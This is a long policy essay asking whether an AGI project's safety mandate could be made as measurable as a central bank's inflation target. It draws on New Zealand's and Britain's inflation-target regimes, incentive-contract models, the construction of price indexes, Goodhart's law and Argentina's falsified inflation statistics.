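# Whether an AGI project's safety mandate can be made as measurable as an inflation target

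## What an insulated board is and why an AGI project might have one

In most rich democracies, an unelected board sets interest rates. Politicians appoint its members but cannot tell them what to decide and cannot easily remove them. A governing body set up this way is called an *insulated board*, and central banks such as the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England are the best-known examples. Voters tolerate the arrangement partly because anyone can check the result by comparing the published inflation rate with the bank's target.

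Several recent proposals would give a single organisation, with its own board, the main role in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. An *AGI project* is the one organisation, public or private, that leads in developing AGI. A legislature that set an insulated board over such a project would presumably give the board two legal duties: a *safety mandate*, to keep the project from causing catastrophic harm, and a *benefit mandate*, to see that the gains reach the public. It is much less clear whether outsiders could judge the board on either duty as readily as they judge a central bank on inflation.

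### Why legislatures tie their own hands

Commitment is a better reason than expertise to hand a decision to a board. Expertise is not enough because experts could publish advice and leave the decision to ministers, as Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, points out in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*. Commitment matters because lower interest rates bring growth and jobs first and inflation later, so a government facing an election has a motive to cut them too far. Bernanke (2010), in *Central Bank Independence, Transparency, and Accountability*, explained that households and firms see the temptation, disbelieve any promise of low inflation, and push up wages and prices in advance. People who never stand for election can make the promise believable. When the British government announced in May 1997 that the Bank of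 England would become independent, yields on long-term government bonds fell sharply, which Bernanke took as a likely sign that investors now expected less inflation.

The drawback is that voters cannot remove the board. Critics of central banks ask why an unelected institution should hold so much power. In *The institutional form of independent central banks*, Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, answered that Parliament sets the Bank's objectives, grants its powers and can amend the whole framework. Parliament does have this authority, but it can use it sensibly only if it can tell whether the Bank has done its job.

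The board also needs a reason to keep to its mandate when no politician can order it to. Tucker (2020), in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, argues that reputation provides one. Board members will probably stick to the mandate if fulfilling it earns them the esteem of their peers and the public, and if they care about that esteem more than about popularity or their next job. But their peers and the public have to be able to tell whether the board has succeeded. Tucker argues that an objective that is vague, or that nobody can monitor, does not constrain the board.

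The economists Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, put a similar thought into a small model. The result of a policy is

$$y = \theta + a + \varepsilon,$$

where $\theta$ is the official's ability, $a$ is effort and $\varepsilon$ is luck. Outsiders see only $y$. The official wants them to think well of $\theta$, since future jobs and a good name depend on it, and they form their opinion by discounting the result for luck. The discount factor is

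$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2},$$

the share of the variation in results that comes from ability. The official works up to the point where a little more effort costs $\lambda$ (taking the value of a reputation for talent as 1). If luck varies as much as ability does, $\lambda$ is one half. If results are nearly all luck, it is close to zero, and so is the incentive to try.

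Two cautions apply when using this model for AI. Noise weakens a politician's incentives too, so the model gives no reason to hand a hard-to-measure task back to ministers. It also leaves out any wish to do the job well for its own sake, and the members of an AGI project's board would face a catastrophe like everybody else. But the model requires somebody to define the measure of performance before the official starts work, which is awkward for such a board.

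An insulated board does not suit every task. In an earlier working paper, Alesina and Tabellini (2004) contrasted monetary policy with foreign policy. Monetary policy takes technical skill, and most people agree in advance on its purpose. Foreign policy is a poor fit because nobody can set reasonably precise aims beforehand and public preferences can shift abruptly, as American ones did after 11 September 2001. An AGI project has features of both. Hardly anyone wants a catastrophe, so a safety mandate has the broad agreement that Tucker thinks insulation requires. But who should receive the gains is a question of distribution, and Tucker doubts that the public wants independent agencies to make big choices of that kind. A legislature's eagerness to delegate is weak evidence that a task suits such a board, because in Alesina and Tabellini's account politicians like to hand over risky tasks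 so that someone else takes the blame.

### Aims, measures and targets

A legislature can give a board two kinds of independence, usually known by the names Debelle and Fischer used in their 1994 paper *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* A central bank has *goal independence* if it may choose what to aim at, such as putting steady output ahead of steady prices. It has *instrument independence* if it may choose the means. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand, whose governor worked to a contract with the government under a 1989 Act, had only instrument independence. Under this arrangement, as the Boston Fed puts it, elected representatives settle the "what" and the central bank settles the "how". A central bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a fixed rate would have neither kind of independence.

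Debelle and Fischer also looked at inflation in 17 industrialised countries. Low inflation was most closely associated with a legal duty to pursue monetary stability and with the central bank's freedom to choose its policy instruments. Rules about appointments and the bank's relations with the government showed no significant link. The sample is small, and they concede that a legal duty isn't necessarily enforced. Still, the result is some evidence that a clear aim matters more than distance from politicians.

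A vague mandate blurs the distinction between setting goals and pursuing them. Congress formally sets the Federal Reserve's objectives, maximum employment and stable prices, but Debelle and Fischer judged that the Fed had considerable goal independence because its mandate was so loose. A board that decides for itself what counts as success is doing part of the legislature's job, even if the statute says the legislature sets the goals.

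A central bank can be judged against a numerical target, which is distinct from its aim and from the measure of that aim. Price stability is the *aim*. A consumer price index is a *measure* of how far the country has achieved it. An annual rise of 2% in that index is a *target*, the value the measure ought to take. According to Money and Banking's *A Primer on Central Bank Independence* (2015), central banks in countries producing two thirds of the world's output announced numerical inflation objectives like this one, which made it easy to see whether policy had succeeded.

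Tucker makes a related distinction, in legal language, between rules and standards. An instruction to achieve a specified inflation rate is a rule for the objective. An instruction to maintain price stability and full employment over the medium to long term is a standard, which leaves plenty of room for argument. A formula that fixes the interest rate itself is a rule for the instrument, and it leaves the board almost nothing to decide. Tucker wants insulated bodies to work under a rule for the objective, partly because legislators have to understand what they have delegated. They could explain to a constituent why low inflation is good, but Tucker doubts that they could explain the equilibrium real interest rate, on which most interest-rate formulas depend.

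### Three designs for an AGI project

The AI systems would be developed from *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train a model by running a program that adjusts an enormous set of numbers, the model's weights, until the outputs improve. Training takes a vast amount of computation. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. Since nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line, developers learn what it can do by testing it. A *safety evaluation* is a test for dangerous abilities or conduct, such as whether the model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon.

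The case for insulating a board that oversees such work partly resembles the case for insulating central banks, because moving fast brings rewards early and any harm comes later. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, warns that fear of rival states may tempt a project to tolerate some risk of catastrophe, and that incentives inside the organisation will favour people with less cautious assessments. The power at stake could also be much greater than it is with central banks. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a scenario in which the project's governing board has final authority over how its AI systems behave, those systems improve very quickly, and the project becomes a de facto world government. That would be a good reason to keep any one politician from directing the board, and a stronger reason to make sure that somebody can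 check it.

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, written for a US government project that has taken over AGI development from private companies, comes closest to the central-bank pattern. Congress would give a civilian-led board of technical experts the legal power to approve or forbid training a large model at a new scale of computation, or using a trained model for listed kinds of research inside the project. The president could choose the board's members and the Senate confirm them, as at two US nuclear safety bodies. At each checkpoint in a model's development, the technical staff would present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for the next step, and they could proceed only if a supermajority of the board agreed. A separate team, not involved in managing the risks, would estimate the probability of each kind of catastrophe that might follow.

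The aims are worded too loosely for a legislator to tell, two years later, whether the board had succeeded. The project should keep assessing how hard it is to control systems more intelligent than people, "retain the flexibility to pivot away from rapid AGI development", and plan for what comes after AGI. The board's own remit is, as far as possible, "technical safety".

The risk team's probabilities are the closest equivalent to an inflation figure, but the resemblance is weak. The team works inside the project, its forecasts concern events that have not happened, and Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody has a well-established method for making them. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the board, not Congress, set the *risk thresholds*, the highest probabilities of stated harms that the project may accept. In Debelle and Fischer's terms, the board would have goal independence over the project's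 most important goal, because it would decide how much danger to accept.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project modeled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network and tied its members' votes to their investments. Nine founding countries would set up the project, stop frontier training outside it and contract the development work to one or more companies. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to pass ordinary decisions alone. Deploying a model, or changing the constraints on the values it follows, would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding countries. The governors would represent their governments, so the board would not be fully insulated, but the Canadian or South Korean legislature would find it about as hard to influence as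 one that was.

Forethought gives the project two aims: to "develop advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity", and to prevent destructive or destabilising uses of it. A draft treaty defines its terms in more detail. Safe models are ones that developers have "extensively tested and evaluated" to minimise the risk of losing control, and that cannot help rogue actors carry out catastrophic plans. Secure models are ones that even a state's hackers could not steal, and that nobody could realistically make unsafe. Beneficial AGI improves people's reasoning and cooperation, protects their rights and helps them live "longer, happier and more flourishing lives". Outsiders could check the testing up to a point, but the treaty does not say how much is enough. The other criteria describe results without saying how to measure them. The draft's numbers, including the vote shares and a limit of $10^{27}$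 operations above which members would need permission to train a model, do not measure success either. If necessary, a committee of experts would decide even whether AGI has arrived.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) tentatively prefers to leave AGI development to companies. In the single-company version, a US-based "AGI Corp" sells shares to investors around the world. Its charter gives the board more frequent meetings and more resources for internal oversight than is usual at a large firm. The US government could block unsafe products or halt the development of more advanced models, but would pledge not to nationalise the company. The board would answer primarily to shareholders.

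Bostrom gives the company no mission. It might be an ordinary corporation or a public benefit corporation, a legal form that gives directors more room to put a public purpose ahead of profit. The phrase "benefit all of humanity" describes the remit of the non-profit bodies that would ideally own some of the shares. This is the one design that comes with published figures, because a listed company reports its profits and the market prices its shares every trading day. A legislator could learn from both how the investors are doing, but not how safe the project is, since the company could post record profits in the quarter before a catastrophe. Bostrom also calculates how unequal ownership would be, on an index where 1 means that one person owns everything. The figure is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide, against about 0.96 for a project owned only by Americans. He uses the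 index to compare designs and does not set the company a target for it.

All three proposals therefore include aims but no measure, so a legislature has nothing to set a target for. It would need a public figure for safety, or for benefit to the public, that is published often enough to matter while the board is still in office and that the project cannot easily improve without becoming safer or more beneficial. The remaining questions are whether such a figure exists and, if not, what a legislature can still check.

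## How an inflation target holds a central bank to account

New Zealand introduced the first formal inflation target, and its system is the easiest to follow because the designers put almost all of it in writing. A 1964 law had required the Reserve Bank of New Zealand to promote growth, welfare, trade and full employment as well as stable prices, which gave the bank so many goals that it always had an excuse for missing one. *Accountability in Practice* (Walsh 1996) reports that inflation averaged more than 12% a year from 1973 to 1985. In December 1989 parliament unanimously passed a new Act that gave monetary policy a single objective, "stability in the general level of prices".

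### New Zealand's contract with its governor

The Act itself set no numerical target. The finance minister and the governor of the bank negotiated one in a separate public document, the Policy Targets Agreement. Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, likened the agreement to an employment contract. The early agreements defined price stability as a rise of 0 to 2% a year in the consumer price index (CPI), which the government's statisticians compiled. They also listed the events that would excuse a miss, such as a jump in world prices, a change in indirect taxes, a natural disaster or a disease that killed much of the country's livestock. Within those terms, the governor alone decided monetary policy, was personally responsible for the result and could be dismissed for missing the target.

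The arrangement also restrained the minister. A government could change the target only in writing and in public, so a minister who wanted a boom before an election would have had to announce the change. Walsh (2015), in *Goals and Rules in Central Bank Design*, treats this restraint as a main purpose of the reform. Roger Douglas, a former finance minister, had wanted to make monetary policy harder to manipulate for short-term political ends.

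The governor had a say in the inflation target but could not set it alone, a limit that theory supports. In his 1995 paper on central-bank reforms, Walsh reports that a central banker who may choose her own performance measure will choose inflation alone and give unemployment no weight, however much the public cares about it. This result comes from a model of monetary policy, so it does not predict which measures an AGI project's board would favor, but it is a reason for caution about Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, in which the board would set its own risk thresholds.

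An early test came in 1996. On the bank's own measure of "underlying" inflation, prices had risen 2.1% in the year to March, a tenth of a point over the limit. The finance minister immediately demanded an explanation. The governor and the chairman of the bank's non-executive directors answered in public letters, and the directors wrote that the breach should not call the governor's performance or continued employment into question. The governor stayed, although the law allowed dismissal.

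Inflation fell from an average of 6.9% between 1986 and 1992 to 1.35% between 1992 and 1994, according to Walsh's figures. It is harder to say how much of this the Act achieved. Surveys suggest that New Zealanders expected low inflation only after they had seen some, so the law alone did not persuade them. Critics of inflation targeting also point out that countries without a target saw similar improvements in the same period.

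### Britain's open letters

The British system relies on embarrassment, with no threat of dismissal. The Bank of England Act 1998 requires the Treasury to define price stability at least once a year, as HM Treasury's *Monetary policy remit* (2025) explains. The chancellor, the finance minister, does so in a public letter to the Bank's governor. Reeves (2024), in *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee*, set the target at 2%, measured by the 12-month increase in the CPI. Inflation of 1% counts as a miss, as does 3%. The 2026 remit kept this target, according to Financial News' *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC* (2026).

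The Monetary Policy Committee then sets Bank Rate, the interest rate the Bank pays to commercial banks on their deposits. The Committee publishes minutes of its meetings and a quarterly report with its inflation projections. The Office for National Statistics, which the Bank does not control, publishes the CPI every month, so anyone can compare inflation with the target.

If inflation is more than 1 percentage point above or below the target, the governor has to write an open letter to the chancellor, who replies in public. The letter must explain why inflation has moved, what the committee is doing about it, how long the return to 2% should take, how the committee has weighed inflation against swings in output, and how all this meets the government's objectives. The Bank normally publishes the letter with the minutes of the committee's next meeting, which gives the members time to agree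 on a strategy before the governor has to defend it. If inflation is still more than a point from the target after three months, the governor writes again.

Inflation of 2.9% is within the 1-point margin, so the governor doesn't have to write a letter, but the committee is still missing its target. The Bank must also give regular reports and evidence to the Treasury Committee, a committee of MPs. The Bank's governing body, the Court, reviews the monetary committee's performance, but the remit contains no penalty.

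The British system allows a good deal of leeway. The committee may let inflation stray for a time if forcing it back would cause "undesirable volatility in output", and it may take longer after an exceptionally large shock. New Zealand's agreement listed the acceptable excuses in advance, whereas the British governor gives them afterwards and has to persuade people. The British approach copes better with unforeseen events but makes the Bank's record harder to score. In December 2026 the Bank told MPs that the core principles should stay but that annual remits and open letters were unusual, as Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026) reported.

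### The temptation, in numbers

A target is useful only if the central bank would otherwise be tempted to do something else. In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed how even a well-meaning central banker could give in to this temptation. Ireland (2020) stresses in *Independence and Accountability via Inflation Targeting* that the central banker in their example wants exactly what the public wants and still produces too much inflation.

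A simple version of the argument runs as follows. Let $\pi$ be inflation measured from its ideal rate, so that if the ideal is 2%, actual inflation of 3% means $\pi = 1$. Let $\pi^e$ be the inflation that people expected when they agreed wages and prices. The bank tries to make this loss as small as possible:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\pi^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\,\big(a(\pi - \pi^e) - k\big)^2.$$

Here $a$ is the extra output that each point of surprise inflation brings, and $k$ is the extra output that politicians want, beyond what the economy can sustain. The weight on output is $\lambda$, a different quantity from the $\lambda$ in Alesina and Tabellini's model. Since wages are already fixed, the bank takes $\pi^e$ as given, and its best choice satisfies

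$$\pi + \lambda a\,\big(a(\pi - \pi^e) - k\big) = 0.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, $a = 1$ and $k = 4$, if people trust the bank and expect $\pi = 0$, the bank's loss is 4 when it keeps its word. If it lets excess inflation rise to 1.33 points, output goes up and the loss drops to 2.67, so it is better off breaking its word. Firms and unions can work this out, so they expect 1.33. The bank's best reply is then 1.78, which they come to expect in turn, and expected and actual excess inflation converge to 2. Nobody is surprised at that point, so output is no higher than if the bank had kept its word, and the bank's loss is 6. In general the excess is $\lambda a k$.

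Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, proposed paying the central banker according to inflation. Suppose that each point of inflation costs the banker a penalty of $\lambda a k$, which is 2 in the example. The condition for the best choice becomes

$$\pi + \lambda a\,\big(a(\pi - \pi^e) - k\big) + \lambda a k = 0,$$

and if people expect zero, the banker now chooses zero. The temptation to create a surprise is as strong as ever, but the penalty exactly cancels it.

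The contract also leaves the bank free to respond to bad news. Suppose that, after people have settled their wages, an energy shock cuts output by 3 points. The bank's best response is to let inflation run 1 point above what people expected, so that output falls by only 2 points. It does this with or without the penalty, because the penalty rises by the same amount with every point of inflation. A rigid rule of zero inflation would also have removed the excess inflation, but output would have fallen by the full 3 points.

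The government only has to observe the inflation rate to enforce the contract. It doesn't have to judge the banker's effort, competence or motives. But it does have to know $\lambda$, $a$ and $k$ to write the contract. A legislature that wanted a similar contract for an AGI project's board would need a number to use in place of $\pi$, and some idea of how much danger the board would otherwise accept for the sake of speed.

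Some central bankers deny that the temptation exists. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, wrote that he "never once witnessed nor experienced this temptation". Frederic Mishkin, a former Fed governor, replied that politicians would press for loose money even if central bankers knew better. The history that Ireland recounts supports Mishkin, since Presidents Johnson and Nixon pressured the Fed's chairmen. If the pressure comes from outside, independence protects the board from some of it, and a published target gives the board a reason to resist the rest.

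### Why no country has quite adopted the contract

In *Independence and Accountability* (1996), written at the Bank of England, Briault, Haldane and King doubted that the contract would work in practice. If people don't believe a government's promise of low inflation, they are unlikely to believe its promise to punish the central bank for inflation that benefits the government. The contract may therefore only move the credibility problem from the central bank to the government. The penalty also has to be the right size, and nobody knows how to set the size when the penalty is embarrassment. Finally, a penalty of a fixed amount per point of inflation implies a reward for every point below the target, which no central bank receives.

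Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, found a way to get the same result without any payments. The government sets the target below the ideal rate by exactly the amount the bank will overshoot. In the numerical example, if the ideal rate is 2%, the government announces 0%, and the bank, still tempted to inflate, delivers 2%. The mathematics works, but Briault and colleagues point out that the bank would lose credibility because the public would hardly ever see it hit its target. A legislature also couldn't judge the bank by whether it hit the target, since a bank doing its job properly would miss by 2 points.

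New Zealand came closest to the contract. A governor who is more likely to be dismissed as inflation rises has much the same incentive as one who is fined for it. The Reserve Bank's budget was also fixed in cash terms, so inflation reduced its real value, although the designers' aim was budgetary discipline. The main weakness was that the minister could renegotiate the inflation limit. Walsh (1995), in *Is New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 an Optimal Central Bank Contract?*, argued that governments would tend to agree to too high a limit, so the Act would reduce excess inflation but not eliminate it.

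### The cost of a stricter target

Walsh's 2015 paper explains why a stricter inflation target doesn't always do more to curb bad incentives. It defines a *performance measure* as the observable variable the public and elected officials use to judge whether the central bank has kept to its charter. The measure's *power* is how much it counts in their overall judgment. A bank that has to care only about inflation is working under a very powerful measure.

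In Walsh's model, the central bank faces two kinds of random shock. Political pressure can make it aim for too much output, and a cost shock, such as more expensive oil, can push up inflation. The government adds a penalty for missing the inflation target, equal to $\tau$ times the square of the deviation, so a larger $\tau$ gives the bank a stronger incentive to hit the target.

Suppose that the weight on output is 0.5 and that each extra point of output adds half a point to inflation. Political pressure makes the bank want output 3 points too high, or else a cost shock adds 1.5 points to inflation before the bank responds. Walsh's equations then give these results, in percentage points:

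| | No extra penalty ($\tau = 0$) | Strong penalty ($\tau = 3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Political pressure: inflation | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Political pressure: output | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Cost shock: inflation | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Cost shock: output | −1.0 | −2.0 |

The strong penalty halves the damage from political pressure. It also halves the inflation that follows a cost shock, but only by doubling the fall in output, because the bank fights inflation it would do better to tolerate.

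The best weight depends on which kind of trouble is larger. When political pressure affects only the bank's aim for output, Walsh's formula is

$$\tau^* = (\lambda + \kappa^2)\,\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_e^2},$$

where $\kappa$ is the effect of output on inflation, $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of the political pressure and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the cost shocks. If the pressures are typically twice the size of the shocks, the ratio of variances is 4 and the best $\tau$ is 3, as in the table. If they are the same size, it falls to 0.75.

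The 1995 contract avoided this trade-off because the temptation in its model is constant and a constant charge can cancel it, whereas real political pressure varies. Real targets are also closer to the 2015 model because they treat a miss in either direction as a failure, and people tend to mind a big miss much more than a small one.

This is a fairly good defence of Britain's mild system. Over a decade, monetary policy has little effect on output and a large effect on prices, so a central bank has few excuses for missing its target on average, though it may have very good ones for missing it in a single year. In the earlier paper on central-bank reforms, Walsh favoured strong incentives for the long run and weak ones for the short run. The same logic would count against attaching heavy penalties to any measure of an AGI project that events outside the board's control could change.

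### Judging the forecast

Even a fair-minded legislator will find it hard to judge a central bank by this month's inflation figure. A change in interest rates takes a year or two to affect inflation fully, so the figure partly reflects decisions made long ago. A war or a bad harvest may also have changed it since then. The board can blame such events, and its critics can't easily tell when that explanation is true.

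Svensson (1996), in *Inflation Forecast Targeting*, proposed judging the central bank's forecast instead. In Svensson's model a change in the interest rate affects output after one year and inflation after two. Inflation two years from now is therefore

$$\pi_{t+2} = \pi_{t+2|t} + \text{the effect of shocks in the next two years},$$

where $\pi_{t+2|t}$ is the best forecast that anyone can make today. The bank can do nothing about shocks that arrive after it has set the rate. It can choose a rate that makes the forecast equal the target, and outsiders can hold it responsible for that. A bank that also cares about output should bring the forecast back to target gradually, and more slowly the more it cares.

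British figures from late 2026 show the difference this makes. Inflation was 3.6% in October, according to Xinhua's *Britain's CPI up 3.6 pct in October on higher transport costs* (2026). The Bank of England's latest formal forecast put it near 5% in the second quarter of 2027, as EconoTimes' *UK Inflation Climbs to 3.6% as Bank of England Sees Further Pressure* (2026) reported. Both figures were well above the 2% target, but a rate rise in November 2026 would have done little to change prices by the following spring. Under Svensson's approach, the governor should have had to answer for the forecast for late 2028 instead.

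The obvious objection is that the bank makes the forecast. A bank that privately wanted 3% inflation could publish a forecast of 2% and carry on. Svensson's answer is that it should publish its model, data and assumptions as well, so that outsiders can check them against forecasts of their own. A government could also set up a separate body to do the checking. If outsiders do spot a gap and criticise it, the bank has a reason to close it. In Svensson's model the forecast ends up above the target by

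$$\frac{b}{1 + \varphi/\delta^2},$$

where $b$ is the gap that the bank would like, $\varphi$ is the strength of the criticism and $\delta$ is a discount factor a little below 1. When $\varphi/\delta^2$ is 3, a bank that wants an extra point of inflation gets away with a quarter of a point.

Criticism works in the model partly because the critics know as much as the bank does. Svensson thought this realistic, since private forecasters mostly see the same data. Critics also need a reason to trust one forecast over another, so Svensson proposed comparing past forecasts with what happened, which takes years of results. Judging a board by its forecast avoids blaming it for bad luck, but people can rely on this method only because they can keep checking forecasts against actual inflation.

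### The miss of 2021 to 2023

The British system faced its hardest test after the pandemic. The governor, Andrew Bailey, reported in a letter published on 23 September 2021 that inflation had reached 3.2% in August, just past the one-point margin above the target that triggers a letter (Bank of England, 2021). Inflation peaked at 11.1% in October 2022, 9.1 points above the target.

In March 2023, with inflation at 10.4%, the chancellor wrote that this was the seventh consecutive exchange of letters about above-target inflation (*Letter from the Governor to the Chancellor*). In the same letter, the chancellor called the government's commitment to the target and to the Bank's independence "absolute". HM Treasury (2024) published another exchange a year later, after inflation of 3.4% in February 2024. The Court also commissioned Ben Bernanke to review the Bank's forecasting. His review, published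 in April 2024, made 12 recommendations, including an overhaul of outdated software.

In a March 2026 speech published by the Bank of England, Alan Taylor described an experiment that bears on whether a miss of 9 points means the committee failed. Taylor joined the committee in 2024 and so had no part in the decisions. The experiment involves an imaginary policymaker who knows in mid-2020 everything that will happen, including Russia's invasion of Ukraine. This policymaker cares only about inflation and will accept any amount of unemployment to bring it down.

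In this scenario, Bank Rate goes above 10% in 2023, compared with an actual peak of 5.25%, and is still about 7% in early 2026. The economy falls into a recession as deep as the one after the 2008 financial crisis, and longer. Inflation still peaks at over 7% and returns to target not much sooner than it actually did. It is then below target more often than not. Taylor concluded that the actual policy had been right.

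The experiment makes it hard to argue that the committee could have held inflation near 2% without an unacceptable loss of output. It is much weaker evidence that the committee chose the best policy available. The imaginary policymaker ignores output completely, which the remit has never required, and Taylor accepted that some people would prefer a path between the two extremes. Raising rates somewhat earlier and somewhat higher might have worked better than either extreme. The analysis also came from inside the institution whose record was in question.

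In Taylor's reading, the committee held back because its members at the time were predicting a deep slump, not because they had deliberately chosen to wait for the energy shock to pass. The economy then proved more resilient than many observers had projected. If Taylor is right, the committee may have made a good decision partly because of a bad forecast. No one could have learned that from the inflation figure alone or by simply comparing it with the target.

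Inflation came down without the heavy losses of output that countries suffered in the 1980s. Taylor also credits the target for this, and thinks it worked because people went on expecting low inflation. This explanation fits the theory, although falling energy prices would have helped under any system.

The remit did not provide for automatic punishment, and none followed. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026) was still addressed to Andrew Bailey as governor. He had resumed writing letters in June 2025, according to HM Treasury (2025), after inflation was 3.5% that April. The government could have changed the target, and Parliament could have changed the law, but both left the central arrangement alone. Because of the target, the Bank could not deny the miss or decline to explain it, but ministers, MPs and voters still had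 to decide whether the explanation was good enough.

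## Why the inflation number is hard to fake

When British inflation was above target from 2021 to 2023, the Bank of England and its critics argued about why it was so high, but both accepted the published figure. The governor's open letters depend on that agreement, because a governor who could dispute or change the figure would have little to explain.

### From shop prices to a published figure

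The US consumer price index is a convenient example because the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles it, documents almost every step. Each month the bureau collects about 94,000 prices for goods and services and about 8,000 rents, according to *Consumer Price Index*, part of its handbook of methods. Data collectors visit shops for about two thirds of the prices and get the rest by telephone or online. They follow the same item in the same shop over time, so that the index reflects changes in prices rather than in what people buy.

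The bureau then averages the price changes within each category. For most goods it uses a geometric mean. If every item counts equally, this is

$$R = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{p_{i,t}}{p_{i,t-1}}\right)^{1/n},$$

where $p_{i,t}$ is the price of item $i$ this month and $n$ is the number of items. If one loaf of bread goes up by 20% and another stays the same, $R$ is 1.095, a rise of 9.5%. An ordinary average would give 10%. The geometric mean is a little lower, which allows for shoppers who switch to the cheaper loaf.

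Finally, the bureau weights the categories by their share of household spending, which it measures in a separate survey. If bread makes up 1% of spending, its 9.5% rise increases the overall index by about 0.1%. The weights are always somewhat out of date. The 2024 index, for example, used spending patterns from 2022 (Matsumoto and Stockburger, 2025, *Measurement Issues in Consumer Price Indexes*).

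A dishonest statistician could interfere at several of these steps. When a product disappears from the shelves, for example, the collector picks a similar one, and an analyst decides how much of any price difference reflects better quality. If a new television costs 10% more than the old model and the analyst thinks the better screen is worth 8%, the index records a rise of only about 2%. Overstating the quality gain would hide inflation, but Matsumoto and Stockburger cite an estimate that all such adjustments outside housing lowered measured inflation by only 0.04 percentage points a year. An agency that set out to cheat could lower it further, though it would have to publish odd methods or depart from its published ones.

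Tampering with the raw prices would take many accomplices. The bureau also keeps the shops and products in its sample secret to protect the shops' privacy, which makes it hard for anyone to hold down only the sampled prices. The weakest point is probably the last step, where a few people see the total before everyone else.

### New Zealand's underlying rate

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had a fair reason to want an alternative to the official measure, the CPI. The CPI included mortgage interest, so when the bank raised interest rates to reduce inflation, measured inflation at first went up. Walsh reports that as CPI inflation rose above the 0 to 2% target range in late 1994, the bank paid increasing attention to an "underlying" rate that left such effects out, and started to call the CPI figure the "headline" rate. In the second quarter of 1995, headline inflation peaked at 4.6% and underlying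 inflation at 2.2%.

Government statisticians calculated the correction for interest costs. The bank's own staff decided which other price changes to remove, such as those caused by taxes or world commodity prices. They removed the effect of a tax change if they judged it had altered the price level by at least a quarter of a percent. The 1996 breach was only a tenth of a percentage point, so a single such judgment could have decided whether the bank had met its target.

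There is little sign that the bank abused this power. It reported breaches on its own measure in both years, and by July 1996 its underlying rate, at 2.3%, was higher than the headline rate of 2.0%. Walsh thought that people trusted the underlying rate because the bank had already brought headline inflation, a figure it did not produce, into the target range and kept it there from 1991 to 1994. Walsh still warned that a target loses much of its value when the central bank produces the statistic itself. The agreement of December 1999, reproduced in Scoop's *Policy Targets Agreement*, defined the target by the CPI "as published by Statistics New Zealand".

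### Money-supply targets and Goodhart's law

In the 1970s the US Congress required the Federal Reserve to set targets for the growth of the money supply, which is roughly cash plus bank deposits. Walsh calls money growth an intermediate target because the public doesn't want it for its own sake and the central bank doesn't control it directly. Steady money growth was supposed to bring steady spending and low inflation.

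The Fed chose its own target ranges, for several definitions of money, and compiled the figures itself. Each year it measured the new target from the level the money supply had actually reached, even if that level was too high, which economists call *base drift*. If the money stock starts at 100 and the target is 5% a year, it should be 110.25 after two years. If it instead grows by 9% in the first year and 5% in the second, it ends at 114.45. The Fed would record one miss and one success, although the stock would still be about 4 too high.

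The link between money and spending also weakened. Charles Goodhart, an economist then at the Bank of England, had observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. This is *Goodhart's law*. The regularity depends on how people behave, and they may behave differently when the policy changes.

In the early 1980s, American banks were allowed to pay interest on current accounts. People moved savings into them, and the narrowest measure of money grew for reasons that had little to do with spending. The Fed played down its target for that measure in 1982 and had stopped setting one by 1987. This is an imperfect example of Goodhart's law, because deregulation would probably have disturbed the relationship between money and spending even if nobody had been targeting money. But it still shows the danger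 of judging a board by a number that matters only because it used to predict something else.

### Argentina's false index

Argentina's government corrupted the price index itself. *Online and official price indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) reports that inflation had become a political problem in 2006, and that in January 2007 the government took control of the national statistics institute, INDEC, and dismissed the people responsible for the index. INDEC put inflation for 2007 at 8.5%, while *The inflation data no one understands* (MercoPress, 2008) reported private estimates of 17% to 22%.

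A lower official inflation figure meant smaller payments to Argentina's bondholders. Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, then a presidential candidate, told Spanish businessmen that about 42% of the country's sovereign debt was tied to an index that included inflation (MercoPress, 2007). But Cavallo thinks it more likely that the government wanted to hide a rise in inflation it believed was temporary, and then found it harder and harder to admit the lie.

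Cavallo, an economist at MIT, checked Argentina's official price index with software that recorded the prices on supermarket websites every day. He combined the prices from the country's largest supermarket chain with the official category weights. Between October 2007 and March 2011, this online index rose by an average of 20.14% a year, while the equivalent official index rose by 8.38%.

One supermarket's website would be weak evidence by itself, since food and household goods make up less than half of Argentina's index. Cavallo therefore tried the same approach in four other countries. In Chile, online inflation averaged 3.00% and official inflation 3.19%. In Venezuela, the figures were 27.43% and 29.38%. The two rates were also close on average in Brazil and Colombia. Prices from a second Argentine supermarket gave much the same result as those from the first. So did a set of products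 under government price controls, because shops raised those prices quickly whenever the controls ended.

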